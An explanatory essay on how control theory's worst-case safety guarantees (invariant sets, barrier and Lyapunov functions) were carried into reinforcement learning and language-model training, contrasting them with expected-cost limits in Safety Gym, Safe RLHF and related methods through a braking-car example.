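# How control theory's notions of safety entered machine learning, and what was lost on the way

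## What safety means in control theory

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to steer systems that change over time, such as aircraft, power grids, chemical plants and robots. A controller measures what the system is doing, sets an action, and repeats this many times a second. Safety has a narrow meaning in the field. A system is safe when its designers can show, from a model of how it behaves, that it will never enter a state they have ruled out.

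Since about 2000, researchers have brought that idea and its mathematics into machine learning. They have applied them to reinforcement learning (where a program improves by trial and error), robots with learned controllers and, since 2023, language models. The guarantee depends on conditions that are much easier to meet for a braking car than for a chatbot, and the car is the clearest example of them.

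### A car and a wall

A car is 30 m from a wall and heading straight for it at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second (5 m/s²). A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/2b before it stops, so this one needs at least 400/10 = 40 m. It has not crashed yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. Even if the driver brakes as hard as possible now, the car will hit the wall in two seconds at 10 m/s.

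Control engineers have a small set of terms for such cases, which *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines for robots in general. The state is a set of variables that is enough to predict what the system will do, given its future inputs. For the car, these are the gap to the wall and the speed; how the car got there makes no difference. The action, or control input, is whatever the controller can set directly, here how hard to brake or accelerate. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the present state and action. In each short interval, the gap shrinks by the speed times the length of the interval, and the speed changes by the acceleration times that length.

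A disturbance is an influence that the controller does not choose. Hsu and colleagues count wind, worn motors and the model's own errors as disturbances, and a worst-case guarantee assumes that all of them stay within a stated bound. The controller is a rule that assigns an action to each state, which machine-learning researchers call a policy.

The failure set contains the states that must never occur. For the car, these are the states with a gap below zero, where the bumper would be inside the wall. A car that stops just touching the wall has a gap of exactly zero, so it has not failed. The specification is the written requirement that the state never enters the failure set.

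The safe set contains only the states from which the controller can avoid failure forever, so it is smaller than the set of states in which failure has not yet occurred. A car with gap g and speed v is in the safe set when g is at least v²/10, so with a gap of 30 m its speed can be at most about 17 m/s. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, regard the difference between the two sets as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, because an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which nobody can avoid breaking one later. Their example is a self-driving car that speeds up as it nears stationary traffic.

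In robot motion planning, the doomed states have other names. *The region of inevitable collision*, a textbook section, gives the example of a vehicle that is 2 m from a large wall and moving at 100 km/h, and notes that the region grows dramatically with speed. For the braking car, the region's depth grows with the square of the speed, from 10 m at 10 m/s to 40 m at 20 m/s and 160 m at 40 m/s. *Inevitable collision states* defines the same idea for both fixed and moving obstacles.

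Usage varies, even between two reviews written for the same journal. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) uses "safe operating states" for states that satisfy the constraint at the moment, such as those where a self-driving car is in its lane. The doomed car is in a safe operating state by this definition, though it would fail the review's strictest requirement, which covers every time step up to the end of the task. Readers of papers on safe learning therefore have to check each time which set "safe" refers to.

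### Sets that a system never leaves

Nobody can check infinitely many future moments one at a time, so control theorists find a set of states that the system does not leave, then check that none of those states is a failure.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines two versions of the property. A set is forward invariant under a given controller when every path that starts in the set stays in it for ever. It is controlled invariant when, from each of its states, some permitted choice of actions keeps the path inside. Take the car states with g ≥ v²/10. If the driver holds a steady 20 m/s, this set is not forward invariant, because the car leaves it when g drops below 40 m. If the driver instead brakes fully from 40 m on, the set is forward invariant. It is controlled invariant in both cases, because that requires only that some driver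 could keep the car inside it.

The mathematics is older than its use in control. In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo published, in German, necessary and sufficient conditions for the solutions of a differential equation to stay in a set. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated the paper into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. The conditions are useful to engineers because they need to be checked only on the boundary of the set. Blanchini and Miani (2008), in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control*, explain this with a square in the space of states, where an arrow at each point on the edge shows the direction in which the system moves. If every arrow points inward or along the edge, and the dynamics are regular enough that each starting point has only one path, then no path that starts in the square leaves it.

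Nagumo's equation had no control input and no disturbance. But in his 1942 paper he distinguished sets in which at least one solution can remain from sets in which all solutions must remain, which matters when an equation has several solutions from one starting point. A control input allows several paths from one starting point by design, since each choice of actions gives a different path. Wang and colleagues therefore use a version of the theorem with inputs, in which a closed set is controlled invariant exactly when, at every boundary point, at least one available action makes the arrow point inward or along the boundary.

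The check takes two lines for the car. Let h = g − v²/10, which is the number of metres the car has to spare beyond its braking distance. The boundary of the set is where h = 0. Driving shrinks the gap at the rate v, while braking at strength b shortens the braking distance at the rate vb/5, so

dh/dt = −v + vb/5.

With b = 5, this rate is zero, so the arrow runs along the boundary and the car stops with its bumper against the wall. With anything less than full braking, the rate is negative and the car leaves the set. We can therefore tell whether the car will stay in the set at all future times by checking a condition on the boundary.

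By the late 1990s there was enough work of this kind to survey, and *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) reviewed its uses in constrained control, robustness, synthesis and optimisation.

Hsu and colleagues define a safe set as any controlled-invariant set that has no state in common with the failure set. Finding one is usually easy. The states in which a car is parked form a safe set, and so do those in which a robot stays still, though they note that some customers may not want a robot that never moves. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap in moderately busy highway traffic and took the off-ramp instead. Engineers want the largest safe set, which for the car is g ≥ v²/10. There is no such ready formula for an aircraft or a walking robot, and a branch of the field called reachability analysis works on computing the largest safe set.

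### The claim in full

With disturbances included, a starting state is safe when the following holds:

There is a controller π such that, for every sequence of allowed disturbances and every future time, the state is outside the failure set.

In symbols, with W for the allowed disturbances and F for the failure set:

∃π ∀w₀, w₁, w₂, … ∈ W ∀k ≥ 0: xₖ ∉ F, where xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, π(xₖ), wₖ).

The definition includes "every future time" because a short prediction misses states from which a collision is already unavoidable. A monitor that predicts one second ahead detects no collision for the car at 30 m, because after one second of full braking the car is still 12.5 m from the wall, moving at 15 m/s.

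The order of the quantifiers also matters. The controller is chosen first, so a single rule has to work for every permitted disturbance. It can respond to the state as the state changes, but it has no advance notice of the disturbance. Blanchini and Miani illustrate this with a warehouse where demand in each period is between 1 and 3 units, production can be anything up to 4, and the stock has to stay between 0 and 4. Setting production to 4 minus the present stock keeps the stock in this range indefinitely, because between 1 and 3 units remain after each delivery. A production schedule fixed in advance can't guarantee this, because the uncertainty in total demand grows by 2 units per period and soon exceeds the permitted range. To hit an exact stock level on a set date, the controller needs to have each period's demand before it sets production, which reverses the order to "for every disturbance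 there is an action".

Many engineers accept a weaker guarantee than safety under every disturbance. In the probabilistic version, the system must avoid failure for all time with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number and the disturbances follow a known distribution. Hsu and colleagues think this is suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for driving, where dangerous events are inherently rare and a statistical assessment can miss them. If δ is above zero, failures can happen even when every assumption is correct. Some methods apply the limit to each time step separately, which lets the risk accumulate over a run. If every step carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, a run of a thousand steps has only a 37 per cent chance of ending without a failure.

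Brunke and colleagues place both versions on a three-level scale. At the top level, the constraints always hold; at the middle level, they hold with a stated probability; at the bottom level, the method only encourages the system to respect them, for example through a penalty. The term "safe learning" covers papers from all three levels.

### Stability, and safety in computer science

Much of control theory is about stability, which people outside the field easily mistake for safety. In the most common sense, a system is stable if it stays close to a desired state or converges to it. Hsu and colleagues point out that neither stability nor safety generally guarantees the other. Suppose a controller has to stop the car 1 m from the wall but acts like a soft spring, so the car overshoots the mark, backs up, and settles. This design is stable on an open road, but with the wall in place the car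 hits it on the first overshoot. Conversely, a driver who wanders round an empty car park all day, always slowly enough to stop, is safe but never settles anywhere.

Stability and safety share tools. The standard proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every path. The system cannot leave a region of low energy, so such a region is a safe set if it contains no failures. But a set can be invariant even if the system is not stable. Blanchini and Miani give the example of systems whose quantities, once non-negative, remain so whether they settle down or grow without limit. Brunke and colleagues list stability guarantees among the safety constraints, so here too the vocabulary was loose before machine learning added to it.

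Computer scientists arrived at a closely related notion by another route. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties one must prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In one of Lamport's examples, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for a fixed number of them, and another process takes them out. The safety property is that neither process adds a message to a full buffer or takes one from an empty buffer. The proof shows that the initial state is legitimate and that any step from a legitimate state leads to a legitimate state.

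That is forward invariance in discrete steps, a parallel that *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (2020) also draws. The processes can take their steps in any order, and the proof has to cover all of them, much as a controller has to cope with every disturbance. But the program is fixed, so nothing in the proof corresponds to the search for a controller. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalls that the two names came from Petri nets, a graphical notation for concurrent processes, and that a rigorous definition of safety followed only in 1984. A process that never takes a step is safe in this sense, like the parked car, so the requirements have to include liveness as well.

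### What a certificate needs

A safety certificate, as Wang and colleagues use the term, is a function of the state whose properties prove that the system can stay safe. It replaces a question about all possible paths with a condition on individual states. (They add that the word does not imply that the condition is easy to verify.) The function h = g − v²/10 is a certificate for the car, of the type that engineers call a barrier function. It is worth something only if somebody has supplied five things:

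- A model of the dynamics. The formula assumes that the brakes bite at once. If they take half a second, the car covers 10 m in that time, and a driver who brakes at the 40 m mark hits the wall at 10 m/s. Hsu and colleagues caution as well that a model in discrete time steps can miss a failure that falls between two of them.
- Knowledge of the state. If the sensor gives the gap as 40 m when it is really 36, the same driver hits the wall at about 6 m/s.
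- A specification. The failure set contains the wall and nothing else. If a cyclist has stopped 5 m in front of it, the car passes that point at 7 m/s, and the proof is still correct.
- Enough control authority. At every point of the boundary there has to be an available action that keeps the system in the set. Full braking does this for the car, and it can serve as the backup when another controller proposes something dangerous. A car with no brakes, on a road with no friction, has no safe state in which it is moving towards the wall.
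- A bound on the disturbances. Hsu and colleagues mention the extreme case of a model in which the disturbance can put the system into any state at all. Such a model is consistent with every possible record of events, and for that reason no guarantee follows from it.

If worn pads reduce the car's braking to 4 m/s² instead of 5, and everything else is as the designer assumed, the controller still waits until the gap is down to the 40 m that h requires and then brakes fully. The car hits the wall at about 9 m/s, since v² = 400 − 2 × 4 × 40 = 80. The boundary condition also fails, because with b = 4, h changes at the rate −v/5, so the margin initially shrinks at 4 m/s when braking begins. The crash happens even though the proof is mathematically correct and the controller followed it exactly.

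A designer who had thought of worn pads could have entered them as a disturbance of up to 1 m/s², about the deceleration a car loses on a ten per cent downhill slope. The safe set for the worst case is then g ≥ v²/8, so the car has to start braking at 50 m. The drawback is that on ordinary days, when the pads are good, the car stops 10 m short unnecessarily.

A guarantee of this kind means that a system will not suffer a specified kind of failure under stated conditions. Makers of self-driving cars call these conditions the operational design domain. For the car, they might be a straight road, a stationary wall, and brakes that give at least 4 m/s². Outside those conditions, the proof does not apply. Sceptics sometimes object that such guarantees promise absolute safety, which nobody can deliver. Hsu and colleagues rightly call that a fundamental misinterpretation. However, somebody still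 has to know whether the car is inside its domain, and the proof does not help with that.

### The vocabulary of machine learning

Reinforcement learning describes nearly the same loop in different terms. Its standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward at each step, and a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state, as in the control engineer's definition of a state. A discount factor usually makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Brunke and colleagues translate between the two fields' terms. Dynamics with a random disturbance correspond to transition probabilities, and a control engineer's cost is a reward with the sign reversed.

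A reinforcement learning algorithm tries actions, records the rewards, and adjusts its policy to increase the expected total reward. It often starts without a model of the dynamics. As Brunke and colleagues describe the traditional division, control theory starts from a model and gives guarantees for known operating conditions, while reinforcement learning starts from data and adapts well to new settings but lacks formal guarantees. After enough simulated crashes, a program could learn to brake about 40 m from the wall without the formula. Its policy would do well on average over the situations it met in training, but its designers would have no guarantee that it works under every allowed disturbance.

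Both fields must deal with partial observation, where the controller's measurements do not determine the state. In fog, the driver may know only that the wall is between 38 and 46 m away. Hsu and colleagues describe two ways to represent such knowledge. One is a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states. The other is the set of states that remain possible. A worst-case guarantee then has to hold for every state in the set, so the driver must treat the wall as 38 m away. Most of the safe-control literature assumes that the state is known.

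A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until a special token marks the end of the reply. As it runs, the network turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers who want to treat the model as a dynamical system often use the activations as a latent state, a learned representation that stands in for the true state.

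Bajcsy and Fisac apply control theory's terms to a chatbot. The action is the next word or sentence, and the chatbot's internal state can be an embedding, a numerical summary, of the conversation so far. The full state also includes the condition of the outside world and the user's beliefs and intentions. The chatbot has no direct access to the user's internal state or to how the user decides what to do next.

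## Safety as a limit on expected cost

Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning allows some failure but limits the average amount. The mathematics came from operations research. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, considered a controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost while keeping the others below set limits. Limiting an average makes sense in such problems, since a communications network that drops one packet in a thousand is working well. Researchers later applied the same formula to robots that must not hit people and chatbots that must not give dangerous advice.

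### One crash in ten

A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with one or more extra cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost c, a limit d and a discount factor γ, the task is to find the policy π that

maximises J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

Here r is the reward, and E is the average over starting states, disturbances and the policy's random choices. The control engineer's definition required the state to stay outside the failure set for every disturbance and at every future time. This formula instead averages over disturbances and sums over time.

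Suppose the braking car incurs a cost of 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected cost of a trip is the probability of a crash, so a policy that crashes on one trip in ten satisfies a limit of 0.1. The limit allows even avoidable crashes. If the car starts 45 m from the wall on one trip in ten and 100 m away on the rest, the policy can hit the wall on every 45 m trip and still satisfy the limit, although prompt braking from 20 m/s would have prevented those crashes.

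Discounting loosens the limit further. With a factor of 0.99, a crash at step 300 counts for 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so a policy that is certain to crash at that step still satisfies the limit. The same is true of any crash from step 230 onwards, which is 23 seconds into the trip at ten steps a second. The safe set g ≥ v²/10 doesn't appear in the formula, so a car incurs no cost when it enters the doomed states, only when it hits the wall.

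### A penalty that adjusts itself

The usual way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method, which Altman (1998) had analysed for total expected costs. It turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called the multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The learner looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible when λ is set to make it as small as possible. If a policy exceeds the limit, a large enough λ can push L down without bound, so no such policy can be the solution. If it is within the limit, the worst λ is zero and only the reward counts. In practice the learner repeats a short cycle:

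1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure its average reward and cost.
2. Change the policy slightly, in the direction that increases reward minus λ times cost.
3. Replace λ by λ + α(J_C − d), or by zero if that is negative, where α is a small step size.

If the limit is 25, the measured cost is 65 and the step size is 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.4, and the next policy update puts more weight on cost. If the cost then drops to 15, the multiplier falls by 0.1. In control theory, this update rule is an integral controller, which reacts to accumulated error and tends to overshoot. To address this, Stooke and colleagues replaced it in 2020 with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard design in control engineering.

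The method promises a policy within the limit only once training has converged. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted the limit to hold throughout training, because a robot arm learning in a factory can hurt somebody before it finishes training. Linear programming could already solve problems with finitely many states and a known model, but it could not train a neural network to control a simulated humanoid with 102 state variables. Their algorithm uses data from the current policy to predict the cost of similar policies. It then picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit, recalculating the multiplier each time. A "trust region" of size δ limits how far the new policy's action probabilities may move from the old ones, because the predictions are accurate only for similar policies.

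Achiam and colleagues proved that an update of this kind can exceed the limit by at most √(2δ)·γε/(1−γ)². Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses the rest. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 1,400ε, so it is loose. It also applies to an average cost.

In the tests, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay in a zone narrower than the circle. A four-legged robot trained by the ordinary Lagrangian method stayed roughly within the cost limit until it learned to run, at about the 350th update. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. The new algorithm kept the cost close to the limit. Fixed penalties did worse than either method. With a penalty weight of 1, the same robot incurred huge costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn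 any reward.

### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave the field a common test. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. They argued that a designer should specify separately what the system must do and what it must not do. A single reward that mixes the two needs a trade-off weight, and nobody can tell before training which weight will give the desired level of safety.

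Their literature review includes work with a stricter definition, which counts an agent as safe only if it never enters a state labelled unsafe, and it mentions reachability analysis. Achiam also had a link to control theory through Shankar Sastry, a control theorist who co-chaired the committee for his Berkeley thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

The suite has 18 constrained environments. A robot (a sliding point, a small car or a four-legged "Doggo") has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box across a floor. The floor also has fragile vases, pillars, moving objects and hazards, which are circles on the ground with no physical effect. The layout changes at the start of every episode so that the robot cannot memorise a route. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average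 of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

This limit is far from what safety meant in control theory. A training run that meets it on average may contain 250,000 unsafe steps out of ten million for a point robot, or 2.5 million out of a hundred million for Doggo.

The results reversed those of 2017. Averaged over the 18 environments, Constrained Policy Optimization kept 78 per cent of the reward that a standard unconstrained algorithm earned, but also 59 per cent of that algorithm's cost above the limit. The Lagrangian version of the standard algorithm cut the excess cost to 3 per cent but kept only 24 per cent of the reward. It earned almost no reward on Doggo, though unconstrained Doggos learned to walk well. Ray and colleagues attributed the failure of Constrained Policy Optimization to approximation errors in harder environments. They had also left out one of its components, a learned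 predictor of failure.

*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), a survey, lists Safety Gym among the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. Safety Gym's popularity helped establish a limit on expected cost as the meaning of "safe". Similar benchmarks, such as *CRAX* (2026), continue to appear.

### A limit of zero

With a limit of zero, the formula comes close to requiring that the car never crash. If costs are never negative and the car has a positive probability p of crashing at step t, its expected cost is at least γᵗp, which is above zero however heavy the discount. A policy can therefore meet the limit only if it crashes with probability zero, which mathematicians call "almost never". The worst-case guarantee is stronger only in that it also covers disturbances that have zero probability of occurring.

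Learners do badly when the limit d is zero. One reason is that J_C − d can't be negative, so the update rule raises the multiplier λ after every crash and never lowers it. The penalty eventually outweighs the reward, and the car learns to stay parked. The usual guarantee that a finite multiplier exists also no longer applies, because it requires some policy to have a cost strictly below the limit, and no policy can have a cost below zero.

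Low crash rates are also hard to measure. A thousand trips without a crash are still consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a crash rate of three in a thousand. Most learning algorithms also choose actions partly at random to explore. At the edge of the safe set, where only full braking keeps the car from hitting the wall, any random deviation from full braking causes a crash.

Most importantly, a learner without a model discovers which states are unsafe by entering them. Ray and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of the standard methods, which must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. A car that occasionally crashes gets a signal only when it hits the wall, 40 m after the mistake. Achiam and colleagues reduced the problem by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. With a perfect estimate and a long enough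 horizon, this addition would penalise the doomed states, which a control engineer can identify from h = g − v²/10 before the first trip.

### From simulated robots to chatbots

In October 2023 a group at Peking University published two papers with at least four authors in common. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a new benchmark in the tradition of Safety Gym. The other paper applied the same formalism to language models.

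Developers commonly finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People want answers to be both helpful and harmless, but these goals can conflict. For example, a clear, complete answer to a question about how to commit murder is more helpful than a refusal but much more harmful.

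*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated judgements of helpfulness from judgements of harmlessness. Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, considering 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness data trained a cost model. Ray and colleagues had suggested that developers could learn costs from human data just as they learn rewards, in reply to the objection that constraints merely move the problem of specification from the reward to the cost.

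Dai and colleagues began by requiring that the cost C(y, x) be at most zero for every prompt x and every answer y the model might give. They judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost over prompts and answers instead. A language model that samples freely cannot meet the original requirement. The network gives every token a nonzero probability, so every harmful text has a nonzero probability too, unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens.

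Moving to an average matters more here than it did for the robots, because this cost can be negative. Training pushes the cost of harmful answers above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it. Nine harmless answers at −1 and one harmful answer at +8 have a mean of −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero because the harmless answers offset the harmful one. A limit of zero on the average therefore doesn't guarantee that harm almost never occurs, as it would if costs couldn't be negative.

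Dai and colleagues used a limit of zero in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. The stricter limit rules out the example above, but it would still allow nine answers at −5 and one at +8, because their mean is −3.7.

The method worked well by its designers' own measure. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model with seven billion parameters. Annotators judged 53.08 per cent of its answers harmful on a set of evaluation prompts, some of which came from attempts to provoke harmful replies. After three rounds of training the figure was 2.45 per cent, and human judges rated the answers much more helpful. Dai and colleagues also compared the first round with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, and none matched the self-adjusting multiplier on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

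The method keeps little of the dynamics. It covers only single exchanges and gives each answer one cost, at its last token, so a long sequence of states and actions is reduced to one scored answer. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restores the sequence by treating a continuing conversation as a process without a fixed end. Its two algorithms need no reward model and provably converge to the best policy. However, the formula discounts later costs, so harm late in a long conversation counts for less than harm at the start.

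Two other papers address the quality of the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal assurance of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint, and extends the method to provide one. Even when a model is very likely to satisfy a constraint on average harm, it can still give a few very harmful answers. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) returns to the 2017 aim of satisfying the constraints during training. Some recent methods train a model by trying slightly altered versions of it on people. This paper requires every version that runs during training, including the altered ones, to satisfy all the harmlessness constraints with high probability.

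### The case for averages

A system can be trained to meet a limit on expected cost using only samples from running it, without a model of the dynamics, which nobody has for a conversation. Lagrangian training has therefore scaled from networks with thousands of parameters to language models with billions, a size at which nobody can compute a safe set.

It also tolerates noise. Annotators in the Safe RLHF project agreed with one another on harmlessness only 67 per cent of the time, and the final cost model classified about 86 per cent of answers correctly as safe or unsafe. Random errors of that kind partly cancel in an average. A rule that applied to every single answer would be wrong about one answer in seven. (Systematic errors, such as a type of harm that the annotators consistently miss, do not cancel in either case.)

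For many purposes the average is also what people want to control. Wear on a gearbox, energy use and mildly rude replies are matters of degree, as packet losses were for Altman. Controlling the average is inadequate when a single failure is intolerable. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of landing an aircraft, where a 99 per cent success rate may not be enough.

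### Limits on every run

Ray and colleagues list several stricter constraints within the same framework and credit them to Chow and colleagues and to Dalal and colleagues. A chance constraint limits the probability that a run's total cost is too high. A constraint on the conditional value at risk limits the average cost of the worst runs, say the worst tenth. A state-wise constraint limits the expected cost of the next action separately in each state. An almost-sure constraint requires the total to stay within the budget with probability one.

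Two Safety Gym robots could both average 25 unsafe steps per episode, one by taking 25 in every episode and the other by taking none in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth.

| Constraint | Requirement | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average of at most 25 | Meets it | Meets it |
| Chance | At most 5% of episodes above 25 | Meets it | Fails, with 10% |
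| Conditional value at risk | Worst tenth average at most 25 | Meets it | Fails, with 250 |
| Almost sure | At most 25, with probability one | Meets it | Fails |
| State-wise, limit of zero | No unsafe action expected in any state | Fails | Fails |

The state-wise version looks closest to control theory, but it considers only one action at a time, so it misses the doomed car at 30 m, as a one-second prediction does. To catch that car, the designer would have to know which states are doomed and apply the cost to them. In 2018, Chow and colleagues tried to identify such states in advance with Lyapunov functions.

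Sootla and colleagues obtain almost-sure constraints by adding one number to the state, the safety budget that remains. It starts at d and changes by

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ.

Without discounting, z is the budget minus the costs so far. If z falls below zero, the task cost becomes infinite. If this happens with any positive probability, the average task cost is also infinite, so a policy with a finite average task cost must stay within the budget with probability one. The argument requires costs that are never negative, because otherwise a run could exceed the budget and later return within it.

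Requiring z to stay at or above zero has the form of forward invariance, with z in the role that h plays for the car. Sootla and colleagues trace the idea to 2005 work in control by Daryin and Kurzhanski. For the car, any undiscounted budget below 1 rules out crashes, whereas a limit of 0.1 on expected cost allowed a crash on one trip in ten. With a discount of 0.99, a crash at step 300 would still fit within a budget of 0.1, but Sootla and colleagues used no safety discount in their experiments.

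The tests covered five training runs of each method, with 100 trials per run. On a pendulum swing-up task, every trial of the new method stayed within the budget, while the Lagrangian methods and Constrained Policy Optimization had trials that exceeded it. On a double pendulum, the older methods stayed within the budget on average, but they exceeded it from some starting positions and gave up performance from others. The new method had a few violations in Safety Gym. A computer can't use an infinite penalty, and very large finite ones caused numerical trouble. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training.

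Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) applied the same construction to text in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. Their system, InferenceGuard, steers the language model's output during generation without changing the model. The state is the prompt, the answer so far and the remaining budget, and the action is the next token. InferenceGuard generates several possible continuations and uses a small network to predict, from the model's activations, which of them will end within the budget. The search then keeps the best of those.

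This setting suits control theory better than a robot does in two respects. The software has access to the exact state, and the dynamics are trivial, since each new token is added to the end of the text. The specification is the weak point. The theorem assumes costs that are never negative, but the experiments score answers with the cost model from Safe RLHF, whose training pushes harmless answers below zero. The proof covers these scores only if the negative values are removed first. The budget was 10, so "safe" in these results means a total cost of at most 10, whereas Dai and colleagues drew the line at zero.

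InferenceGuard kept 91.04 per cent of answers within the budget when it steered Alpaca-7B, and 100 per cent when it steered Beaver-7B-v3, a model already trained with three rounds of Safe RLHF. The first figure falls short of the theorem's "almost surely". The theorem applies to an optimal policy and assumes that one with a finite cost exists, whereas the real search examines a limited number of continuations and relies on a network that can mispredict. If every continuation it tries goes over the budget, the search has no proven backup. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) to future work.

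## Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning

A limit on expected cost involves no certificate, meaning a function of the state that proves a claim about all future behaviour. Other researchers tried to keep the certificate, starting with the oldest kind, the Lyapunov function, which the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892 as a way to prove stability. Reinforcement learning researchers came to use his name for guarantees of very different strength.

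### A quantity that only falls

A Lyapunov function gives each state a number. The number is zero at the state where the system should settle and positive everywhere else, and it falls along every path the system can take. In mechanical systems, the function is often the energy. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a ball rolling on a flat surface. The ball loses energy to friction, so we know it will stop, though perhaps not where or when.

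Suppose the car is crawling towards a mark 1 m before the wall, and its controller sets the speed in metres per second to half the remaining distance e in metres. With V = e²,

dV/dt = 2e · de/dt = 2e · (−e/2) = −e².

This is negative everywhere except at the mark, so the car converges to the mark.

A path that starts in the set of states with V at or below some number c cannot leave it, because V would have to rise, so the set is forward invariant. Inside the set, V keeps falling. If the set is bounded and the dynamics are continuous, V can't level off above zero, because its rate of fall would then stay above some fixed minimum and eventually take V below zero. V therefore tends to zero, and since only the target state has V = 0, the system converges to the target. Any such set lies inside the target's region of attraction, which consists of all states from which the system converges to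 the target.

The car example also shows that a proof of stability may not prove safety. If the car starts 30 m from the wall, e is 29 and V is 841. Since V never increases, the car must stay in the set of states with V ≤ 841, but that set also contains e = −29, which is 28 m behind the wall. This V therefore rules out a crash only for cars that start within 1 m of the mark, even though the controller never overshoots, whatever the starting distance.

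In the 1980s Zvi Artstein and Eduardo Sontag developed the control Lyapunov function, a version for systems with inputs. It requires only that in every state some available action makes V decrease. The two kinds of Lyapunov function differ in the same way as forward and controlled invariance.

### Choosing among safe controllers

Perkins and Barto proved their guarantee before any learning took place. In their method, an engineer designs several controllers that all decrease the same Lyapunov function L, and the learner only chooses which one to run next. If every available choice either takes the system into a target set or lowers L by at least Δ, the system reaches the target within L/Δ steps, rounded up, where L is its starting value. Otherwise L would have fallen to zero or below outside the target, where it is positive by definition. The proof assumes nothing about the learner, so it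 holds even if the learner is half-trained or choosing at random.

Perkins and Barto's main test was a simulated pendulum that had to swing up and balance. Its motor could exert only 0.225 of the torque gravity exerts on a horizontal pendulum, so the pendulum had to swing back and forth to build up energy. With θ the angle from upright, ω the angular speed and u the motor torque, the energy is 1 + cos θ + ½ω², and it changes at the rate ωu. Pushing in the direction of motion therefore adds energy. Once the energy reaches 2, the motor can switch off and the pendulum coasts to the top. Perkins and Barto defined the Lyapunov function L as 2 minus the energy and designed two controllers that push with the motion, one at full strength and one at half strength. The learner chose between them once a second.

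For comparison, another, less restricted learner chose among full torque one way, full torque the other way and a standard balancing controller. In the first ten test trials, the restricted learner always reached the goal, in 25 seconds on average. The freer learner reached it in about half the trials and averaged 584 seconds, with trials cut off at 900. By the end of 20,000 trials, the freer learner took 18.7 seconds and the restricted one 21.0. The freer learner had learned to push against the motion, which the Lyapunov condition forbids. This turns the pendulum round sooner, so it loses a little energy at first but gains more later. The freer learner could also keep pushing after the energy reached 2.

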